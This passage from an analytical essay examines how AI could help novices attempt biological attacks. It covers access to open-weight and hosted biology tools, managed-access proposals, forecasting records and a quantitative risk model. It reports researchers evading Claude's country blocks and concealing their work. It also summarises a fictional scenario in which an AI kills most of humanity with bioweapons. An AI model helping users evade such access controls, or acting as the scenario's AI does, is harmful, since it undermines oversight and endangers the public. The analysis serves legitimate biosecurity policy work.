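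The few existing safeguards may not last. Some developers, including those of Evo 2, leave certain viral sequences out of the training data, but if the weights are public, users can train the model further on the missing sequences. The Frontier Model Forum says that general-purpose AI may also help people approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software. A scenario author who assumes a tool will be inaccessible in 2028 therefore has to explain why. For an existing open tool, it is better to assume that every actor can obtain it but only those with enough skill can use it.

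### Physical access

Physical access is a separate condition that can still limit a group after everyone has digital access. It covers materials, equipment and workspace, and sometimes made-to-order DNA or a contract laboratory, which runs experiments for paying clients. The untrained group can download its AI coach in an afternoon and still fail because a supplier asks which institution it belongs to.

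DNA synthesis companies already run some of the strictest checks. Many compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. When they find a match, they look more closely at the customer, often asking for proof that the institution is genuine and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) notes that these customer checks are stricter than any it proposes, even for the riskiest software.

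Physical checks also have an advantage over digital ones because they apply to each new purchase. A government cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, but it can tighten the rules on suppliers the following month, and an attacker who has not yet placed an order will have to meet the new rules.

Physical access limits some actors more than others, and it hardly limits insiders. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that the need for laboratories, trained staff, equipment and suppliers still limits misuse but is becoming a weaker obstacle, partly because some vendors do not screen orders. Physical access also depends partly on AI. Microsoft researchers have studied whether biological AI tools could undermine DNA screening, and they restricted access to their most sensitive results. A scenario should therefore specify each actor's physical access separately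 and state which checks are in force at the time.

### Managed access and its critics

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It ties the strictness of the checks to two things, the risk of the tool and whether the user receives a full copy or only sends requests to a hosted version:

| Risk of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
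|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user might need only a working email address and a connection to a relevant institution to count as identifiable and legitimate. The developer might also hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for publications, to establish the user's reason for wanting access. It could ask for funding documents or contact a colleague to confirm a specific project. Hosted versions get lighter checks because the developer can watch for odd patterns of use, keep its safeguards in place and end a user's access.

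Anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but Google DeepMind gives the model weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and tools in its pandemic preparedness platform. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that developers check their users, based on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. It argues that filtering a tool's output works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a design will do.

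Scientists' main objection is that other researchers need the code, data and weights to check a result or build on it. Many journals and funders also require authors to share them, and some developers Carter and Butchello interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. The framework treats peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, but an independent critic would still have to apply to the developer whose work they want to criticise.

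Checks on affiliation and publications can also be unfair, because they favour people at rich, well-known institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. A platform run by the US government might put off foreign users, and one interviewee said that some scientists fear giving their names because their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello suggest using flexible criteria and having a person judge the evidence instead of an automated check. Both cost money, and a university laboratory that built a tool on a short grant may have nobody to process applications three years later.

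The best defense from proponents of hosting is that it can widen access, because a scientist without powerful computers or programming skills gains more from a simple web page than from a folder of code. This is right, but hosting also makes the tool easier for inexperienced attackers to use. The case for hosting therefore depends on monitoring, which its proponents call underdeveloped.

The framework's effect on openness depends on how many tools need restricting. Besides the 13 "red" tools in the Global Risk Index, 15 of the 57 were "amber", meaning that they need individual follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. About half of these leading tools therefore raised less concern, and the proportion is probably higher among ordinary ones. Restricting a small number of new, high-risk tools seems worth the inconvenience, although it would do nothing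 about the risky tools that are already public.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Three cases concerned viruses and two mainly toxins or venoms. In all five, users got around controls that block access from certain countries, and some also obscured what they were working on. Anthropic closed the accounts behind one platform that served dozens of researchers, but the platform's operator was back within days.

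Claude's help varied a great deal. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters let most of the toxin research through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

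These cases are good evidence that skilled people in blocked countries want American models for sensitive biology and can get them, but poor evidence that anyone planned to cause harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes "potential plots", but Anthropic says that it is not claiming the scientists intended harm, and that the cases do not point to an imminent threat. Hiding one's country is weak evidence of intent, because anyone in a blocked country would have to do so to use Claude, even to design a vaccine. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

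The report also does not establish that anyone made a weapon, or that the scientists would have done worse with another model. Outsiders cannot check the cases, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and most techniques. The company chose which cases to publish and uses them to argue for programmes that give trusted users access to its strongest biological capabilities.

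That argument is incomplete. These were working scientists, several with institutional backing or state funding, so many could have produced the affiliation, publications and project documents that Carter and Butchello's checks require. Anthropic would have learned who they were from vetting, but somebody would still have had to decide which institutions and governments to trust.

A country block in a scenario should therefore slow an organised group of specialists but not stop it. The untrained group may be in a permitted country with no need to hide, but it lacks the laboratory that these scientists already had.

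### Testing the idea on AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the best-known recent AI scenario. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. By late 2025 its model Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help with designing biological weapons, though the company says it will refuse. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. Outside testers retrain a copy, which then coaches amateurs alarmingly well, but the public version runs on OpenBrain's servers and resists attempts to get past its refusals. No terrorist causes a pandemic. (In one of the two endings, the AI itself kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030.)

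AI 2027 handles several levels of access carefully. It distinguishes a model on the company's servers from the same model held by a terrorist, and when China steals the weights of another model, Agent-2, they stay with the Chinese state. Its treatment of open weights is weaker. It defends the absence of an engineered pandemic partly on the ground that open models would be too weak to help enough.

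The measured lag makes this defence hard to sustain. If open-weight models matched Agent-1 four to ten months after late 2025, anyone could have had its "substantial" help by the end of 2026. Even if the count starts a year later, to allow for the time OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, the date moves only to 2027, and the story runs to 2030. The defence therefore requires another assumption, such as that Agent-1's help falls well short of what an attacker needs, or that governments stop open releases.

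One possible reply is that AI speeds up research so much in AI 2027 that open models fall ever further behind OpenBrain's. That would help defenders, who could use the stronger models to prepare, but it would not make the open models any weaker, and a terrorist needs only one that is good enough for the task. The physical barriers, and the small number of people who want a pandemic and would keep working towards one, are a firmer defence because neither depends on how good open models become.

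## Putting dates on a scenario

The weak point in AI 2027 is visible only because the scenario gives dates. If it had predicted that AI would "eventually" help terrorists and that open models would stay too weak to matter, no measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones could have counted against it.

Dates also let people check a scenario before its main event. Given the open-weight lag, the untrained group can download its AI coach in February 2028 only if a closed model can do the same job by October 2027. If none can by the start of November, the scenario is running late, and its author knows three months before the planned download.

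### Adding up the delays

The date that matters most to defenders is the date of exposure, the earliest point at which the actor could have both the AI's help and enough preparation to use it. It is a sum:

date of exposure = date a frontier model crosses the threshold + delay until the actor has access + the actor's preparation time

Frontier models are the most capable ones in existence. Nobody knows any of the three terms exactly, so each needs a range. The ranges below are assumptions for illustration:

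| Term | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| A frontier model can coach a beginner as well as an experienced technician | January 2027 to December 2028 |
| Someone releases an equally good open-weight model | 4 to 10 months later |
| The group prepares with the model's help | 6 to 24 months |
| **Date of exposure** | **November 2027 to October 2031** |

The access delay is the measured lag in general ability. The low end of the preparation time roughly matches the "several months" that *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) mentions for a novice's complete laboratory workflow. The rest is guesswork, and the resulting window is almost four years long.

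Exposure would fall at either end of that window only if all three terms were at the same extreme. If the terms are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that exposure falls between about November 2028 and October 2030. But the terms are probably correlated. Fast progress would bring the threshold forward and also produce a better coach, which would shorten the preparation, so the realistic spread is wider than those two years.

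The access delay contributes only 6 of the window's 47 months, while the threshold date contributes 23 and the preparation time 18. Better measurements of the open-weight lag would therefore hardly narrow the window. An author can narrow it by fixing the date of an event. If the group downloads its coach in February 2028, only the preparation time remains uncertain, and exposure falls between August 2028 and February 2030. This narrower window depends on the February date being accurate.

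The sum also assumes that the group starts preparing when it gets the model. If a group has been practising since 2026, the author should subtract that head start. A specialist with an account on a closed service has almost no access delay. Exposure also may not lead to an attack, since Righetti estimates that most would-be attackers give up within six months, before even the shortest preparation time in the table is over.

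### Estimating when a model will cross the threshold

One way to estimate the threshold date is to extend a trend in test scores. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, does this for AI that can help experts develop novel weapons. Its author found no clear trend in the biological evaluations and turned to METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024. The time needed to reach eight hours is then:

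4 months × log₂(8 ÷ 2.28) ≈ 7 months

This gives roughly April 2026 for models that succeed at eight-hour tasks 50% of the time, but the author wanted a success rate of 80%. The 80% horizon had usually been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reaching eight hours takes two more doublings, which moves the date to December 2026.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, the same calculation gives autumn 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd faced this kind of choice in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to often picking a point halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also misread the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise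 from 2% to 4% on a test is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

A trend can also hold and still give the wrong date if the test doesn't measure the capability that defines the threshold. Tests on long software tasks don't measure the ability to develop weapons, and the blog post itself calls such measures "at best very weak proxies".

Surveys of experts need no proxy, because an author can ask about the threshold directly. But experts in a subject may know little about how fast AI is improving at it, and even AI researchers have made poor forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026.

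The remaining method is to ask people with good forecasting records, such as superforecasters. According to Todd, they and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Superforecasters earned their records mostly in geopolitics, where it is usually a good start to assume that things will change slowly, and that habit probably led them to underestimate AI progress.

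A group with fewer credentials did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, who tended to be junior AI professionals expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the others on a different panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of *2026*.

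The same 421 people were less successful with biology. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. One event cannot show that 30% was too low, since events with that probability happen three times in ten. Epoch AI finds better evidence in the forecasters' written reasons, because many did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. But the forecast was about a company's decision, and OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence of such help. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the model and wrong about the rating. The same problem arises when a scenario uses a developer's announcement to date a capability threshold.

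### Two misses in opposite directions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores expert forecasts, has run two studies on biological thresholds. In the first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of practical laboratory problems. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030. When the researchers checked with SecureBio in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team.

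The forecast was off by at least five years on a question that took only months to settle. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that models had probably also passed a second threshold, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. Much of the error probably came from misjudging what models could already do. People who don't know how good current models are will start any projection from the wrong place, so a survey should show participants the latest scores before asking for dates.

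The second study concerned the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would finish all three core tasks:

| Median forecast | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
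| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. The 5.2% is uncertain because so few novices finished, but a rough calculation gives a plausible upper limit of about 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high. The superforecasters still came closest, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so another study could rank them differently.

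The virologists also made a different kind of mistake, mostly by expecting beginners to do well even without AI. Perhaps, after years in the job, they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, a smaller proportional gain than the doubling the superforecasters expected, from 8% to 16%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the gap is large.

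Using the models lowered expectations inside the trial too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants with AI became less convinced over six weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Together, the two studies suggest that test scores rose faster than informed people expected and that practical help arrived more slowly. These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different dates. A scenario writer who relied on the experts' date for the virology test would have been years late, and one who then assumed that beginners become capable as soon as a model scores highly on that test would have been too early. A scenario about what people can do in a laboratory needs a date for that ability, and the test score is at most an early sign of it.

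The gap between scores and practical help may be closing. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice explained part of the failure that others had blamed on a lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better.

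This makes the forecasters' revised predictions look cautious. After learning the result, they expected 7% of novices with AI to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Their first forecast had been 27%. They may have overcorrected by treating one trial of now-outdated models as a guide to the next four years. Repeating the trial would settle this and do more to date the threshold than another survey.

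### Checking a published timeline

*AI and Biological Risk* gave median dates for four thresholds, which makes it one of the few biological timelines whose accuracy anyone can check. A median date is one that the author thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.

| What AI can help with | Median date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts obtaining and using known weapons | Already passed in 2025 | Likely, though trials with experts have covered only written plans |
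| Novices obtaining and using known weapons | Late 2025 | Depends on the standard of proof |
| Experts developing novel weapons | Late 2026 | Not crossed, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Novices developing novel weapons | Early 2028 | Too soon to tell |

The date at which AI crossed the threshold for helping novices with known weapons varies by more than a year, depending on the standard of proof. None of that variation comes from uncertainty about the future. Anthropic's precautionary classification of May 2025 came before the blog post. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, met OpenAI's version of the threshold, which would make the forecast almost exactly right. Anthropic concluded only later in 2026, and with some uncertainty, that one of its models could meaningfully help novices. The threshold has still not been crossed for anyone who requires a laboratory trial with a clear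 positive result.

The late-2026 forecast has a few weeks left to run, and its software proxy is roughly on schedule. The blog post's assumptions implied an 80% time horizon of about two hours in April 2026, and Todd reports that it had already reached three. Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of the year looks on track, though it is a little short of the post's forecast of eight. Yet in November Anthropic judged that its newest model was below the threshold for novel weapons. If the proxy reaches its forecast level roughly on time but models have not crossed the threshold, the weak part of the forecast was the assumed connection between the two.

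The author also named two indicators for this threshold, which so far have given conflicting results. The first was that leading AI companies would report reaching it, and the second was credible reports of new biological discoveries that AI had made possible. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. A Copenhagen-trained researcher has said that this was essentially the same as his former team's unpublished finding. Even if the credit were undisputed, finding a pattern in a database is far from developing a weapon. The second indicator was too loose, because ordinary scientific progress was bound to trigger it.

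By this assessment, the timeline has one forecast that was probably right, one that was right under some definitions and one that looks too early. That is a respectable record for a single author, but three forecasts are far too few to show whether the early-2028 date is reliable. The author tied that date to the arrival of AI that matches humans in general, and was too unsure about that arrival to name a month.

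### The wider record

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most of the errors underestimated progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and models reached 53% a year early. On FrontierMath, they reached 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% Todd had expected in 2030. AI experts also predicted slower progress than occurred, but they were more accurate than superforecasters. Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

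Most of these forecasts were about tests and revenue, and the laboratory trial gives reason not to assume that practical abilities improve at the same speed, so not every date in a biological scenario should be moved earlier. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But the same people forecast revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, and the total was $30.4 billion, so there is no simple rule that test results improve quickly while the rest of the world changes slowly.

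The record also covers a period when progress sped up, so almost any cautious forecaster would have underestimated it. The same caution could prove accurate if progress levelled off. A reasonable adjustment is to set earlier dates for test scores than experts suggest, but keep a wide range of dates for practical help.

In Todd's account, AI 2027 has held up well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. At that rate, something it placed two years after publication would happen after about 27 to 34 months. However, AI 2027 gave modal dates, the single most likely ones, which are often earlier than medians. If an event has a 40% chance of happening in 2027 and a 20% chance in each of the next three years, the modal year is 2027, but there is a 60% chance that the event happens later, and the median year is 2028. Readers who mistake modal dates for medians will think forecasters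 expect events sooner than they actually do.

### Does a precise date mislead?

Critics of dated scenarios rightly object that a date like "February 2028" can be mistaken for knowledge. Like other vivid details, it also makes the story more convincing but less probable. Officials may plan for that month and relax when it passes. If the warning turns out to be a year early, people may dismiss the danger itself, even though the group in the story would be just as dangerous in 2029.

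An undated scenario cannot be proved wrong. If its author says only that beginners will one day have a capable AI coach, every year without one is consistent with the story, and nobody can learn from the author's mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, was able to evaluate his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* because its scenario was set in specific years. The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions for the year ahead, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. This hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, but readers can look them up and judge that for themselves.

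Vague wording can mislead readers too. People who read that a scenario is "near-term" will supply their own date. One reader may take it to mean next year and another the 2030s, and the author will not find out.

The story should keep its specific date, with the window beside it and a note on whether the date is the most likely, the median or the earliest plausible. For the untrained group, the author could write that the download happens in February 2028, that this date is on the early side, and that exposure could come at any time from late 2027 to 2031. The author should also state in advance what result would count as a miss. If no closed model can coach beginners to the stated standard by the end of 2028, the assumed range for the threshold was wrong, and the author must revise it and explain what changed.

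## From a scenario to an estimate of risk

How much a government should worry about the untrained group depends on when it could be ready, but also on how many such groups exist, how many of them try and how often an attempt ends in an epidemic. Righetti estimated the last three for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group tries to start an epidemic with a known virus.

### Six numbers for a lone attacker

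Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people × share with the laboratory skill × share who get past the other obstacles × share who try that year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"People" means everyone in the world who could afford the equipment. The laboratory skill is the ability to make the virus in a working laboratory without having to evade the police. The other obstacles include suppliers' checks, setting up a laboratory in secret and avoiding arrest. An epidemic counts if it kills at least 10,000 people.

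Righetti estimates most of these separately for three groups of people, first without new AI help and then for a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. In that future, a trial has found that AI lets 10 more in every 100 science graduates complete the laboratory work, expert judges have rated novices' AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory", and nobody has yet added safeguards in response. The table gives both values where AI changes a figure. The bold rows follow from the others.

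| | Biology doctorates | Science or engineering degrees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory skill | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who get past the other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| **People able to carry out an attack** | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
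| Number per million who try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Expected attacks per year** | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0077 attacks a year without the new AI help and 0.0564 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%. Small differences are expected because Righetti's figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every input from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times.

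The third row of figures in Righetti's results tables is mislabelled. The label describes it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but elsewhere Righetti calls essentially the same figures a success rate, and explains that people with doctorates have the higher rate because they can more easily satisfy suppliers. The totals confirm that the row gives the share who get through. If it gave the share who fail, about 230,000 people could carry out an attack today, not the 89,000 that Righetti reports, and the risk with AI would be 2.7% a year.

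AI leaves this row unchanged, even though the scenario includes help with planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI makes planning easier, but the people who can manage the laboratory work only with its help are less capable on average than the few who could have managed it without AI.

The chance that any single attempt causes an epidemic stays small. For someone without a science degree, it rises from about 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 1,900 (1% × 26% × 20%). The untrained group is more persistent than most and should do better than this average, but its success would still be a rare exception.

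For the last input, Righetti looks at natural epidemics and assumes about 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an average that includes many years with no epidemic. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a life. Both annual figures are probably too low on the model's own assumptions, since 0.15% of 2.5 million is already 3,750. The 2,000 is the simulation's median, but expected deaths should be the mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards.

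### Why ability rises faster than risk

In Righetti's simulation, the number of able people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because nearly all the newcomers belong to groups that are much less likely to try than people with biology doctorates. This holds even after Righetti doubles those groups' rates to allow for people whom a capable AI might tempt. People with biology doctorates make up a fifth of the able population today but three-quarters of the risk, because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. AI only doubles the number of able people with these doctorates. The average rate across all able people therefore falls from about 0.08 attempts per million people a year to 0.05.

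Changing the inputs one after another shows what the sevenfold rise depends on:

| Assumptions | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No new AI help | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| AI also helps the other two groups in the laboratory | 0.68% |
| More people without doctorates also try | 1.13% |

A trial with science graduates could confirm only the first of these changes, which alone would triple the risk. The rest of the increase depends on Righetti's judgement about people outside the trial and about how many of them AI would tempt.

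Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI help and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The top of the first range is above the central estimate for the AI scenario. The ranges can overlap like this even if AI raises the risk substantially, because the two estimates share most of their uncertainty. For example, if everyone is ten times less likely to try than Righetti assumes, both estimates fall to a tenth, but AI still raises the risk sevenfold.

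The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median risks of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. They broadly agreed with Righetti, but this is weaker support than it seems because they had read Righetti's reasoning in a draft before they answered. Reviewers also disagreed so much with each other that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Three declined to raise the number of people who try, and one called doing so "too speculative". Keeping that number unchanged gives the 0.68% in the table, close to the reviewers' median.

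Righetti then considers a future in which AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes that such an epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### Asking forecasters for the final answer

A researcher can also skip the stages and ask people directly for the probability of an epidemic under various conditions. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers.

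AI had already done so by April 2025, years before most of them expected. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore put the risk at 1.5%. That reading is doubtful because, when the survey asked them to suppose that it would happen by early 2026, they may have pictured a world in which AI was also improving much faster at everything else. Their higher forecast could reflect harm caused by AI's ability to pass the test or harm from other changes that passing it would signal, and the survey answers do not separate the two. When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median was still 0.3%, although AI had already passed the test.

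Parry and colleagues used a more informative condition. They asked their 77 forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the laboratory trial of 153 novices with newer models:

| Novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If 5% of novices finish with the internet alone, a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubles the risk. This link is much weaker than in Righetti's model, partly because the forecasters were estimating something broader. Their "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how skilled novices are. The three answers fit quite well with an annual risk of 0.2% that has nothing to do with novices, plus 0.1% that grows in proportion to the number who succeed, which would give 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Each answer is a median of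 many people's views, though, so perhaps no individual forecaster thinks this way.

The result of the real trial changed these views only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their original estimates had varied widely, with a quarter at 0.005% or below and another quarter at 1% or above. Forecasts for the imagined trials were closer together in the second survey, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

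The experts in the 2025 study also estimated how far safeguards could reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With the same AI capability, this fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their best models closed and protected them against attempts to get round refusals, and if the law made DNA suppliers check customers and orders. The experts expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They had no experience of such a policy to draw on, and its first condition would be hard to meet. As long as anyone can download capable open-weight models, the 0.4% is a poor guide to what the other measures would achieve.

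The experts' estimates are probably no more precise than "about 1%". The median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a written test (1.5%) than if it enabled half of all non-experts to do the laboratory work (1.25%), even though the second outcome would be far more alarming.

### Finding the level at which risk passes a limit

An analyst can also run a risk model backwards, by choosing a limit on risk and working out what capability would reach it. Some industries already set such limits. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities instead of risk.

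Suppose that a government chose a limit of 0.5% a year for epidemics caused by lone attackers. (The figure is invented.) Keeping every other input in Righetti's model at its value without new AI help, the analyst raises science graduates' laboratory success rate, *L*, until the risk reaches the limit:

0.2 × (0.0061 + 0.156 × *L*) = 0.005, so *L* ≈ 12%

Here 0.2 is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and 0.0061 is the number of attacks expected each year from the other two groups. The 0.156 is the number that science graduates would carry out if all of them had the skill (20 million × 26% × 0.03 per million). The same calculation with other attempt rates, most of them within Righetti's range, gives very different answers:

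| Science graduates who try, per million per year | Laboratory success rate at which risk reaches 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | Never, even at 100% |
| 0.03 | 12% |
| 0.06 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% |

Anyone who sets a capability threshold to limit risk is therefore also assuming something about how many people would try. In the trial with mid-2025 models, AI probably enabled at most about 7 more novices in every 100 to finish. The trial's tasks were easier than the whole job. If they had been as hard, the result would rule out the rise from 1% to 12% but not the rise from 1% to 6%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

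Varying one input at a time can also miss the worst cases. According to Righetti, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise to these levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. The two could easily rise together, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work.

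### Searching the combinations

Scenario discovery is a systematic way to find such combinations. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) say it defines scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals (*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). Bryant and Lempert set out a computer-assisted version in 2010, and Uncertain Futures' *scenario discovery* lists later uses in climate policy and water management.

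The analyst runs a model many times with different combinations of inputs and marks the runs in which the policy fails. An algorithm then searches for a short description of the failures, such as "input A is high and input B is low". A good description includes most of the failures (high coverage), and most of the cases it includes are failures (high density). It must also be simple enough for people to use, and these three aims often conflict.

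Righetti's model is simple enough to do a small version by hand. Take four laboratory success rates for science graduates (1%, 5%, 11% and 20%), three shares who get past the other obstacles (10%, 26% and 70%) and three attempt rates (0.003, 0.03 and 0.3 per million). That makes 36 combinations, and in 14 of them the annual risk exceeds 0.5%. Three possible descriptions of those 14 are:

| Description | Combinations included | Of these, over the limit | Density | Coverage |
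|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success is at least 11% | 18 | 9 | 50% | 64% |
| The attempt rate is 0.3 per million | 12 | 10 | 83% | 71% |
| The attempt rate is 0.3 per million and laboratory success is at least 5% | 9 | 9 | 100% | 64% |

The description based on AI's effect in the laboratory is wrong half the time. The one based on the attempt rate works much better, and also requiring a modest level of laboratory success removes the remaining false alarms but misses one more dangerous case. A scenario author could conclude that a scenario in which many more people try, with only moderately good AI, deserves as much attention as one with a brilliant AI coach.

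The result depends partly on the ranges. In this example, the attempt rate varies a hundredfold and laboratory success only twentyfold, so the attempt rate was likely to matter more. The combinations are also not equally likely, so 14 out of 36 does not mean a 39% chance of exceeding the limit. But the method has an advantage over the two-by-two matrix, which requires planners to decide which two uncertainties matter most before doing any analysis.

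### Rare events give little feedback

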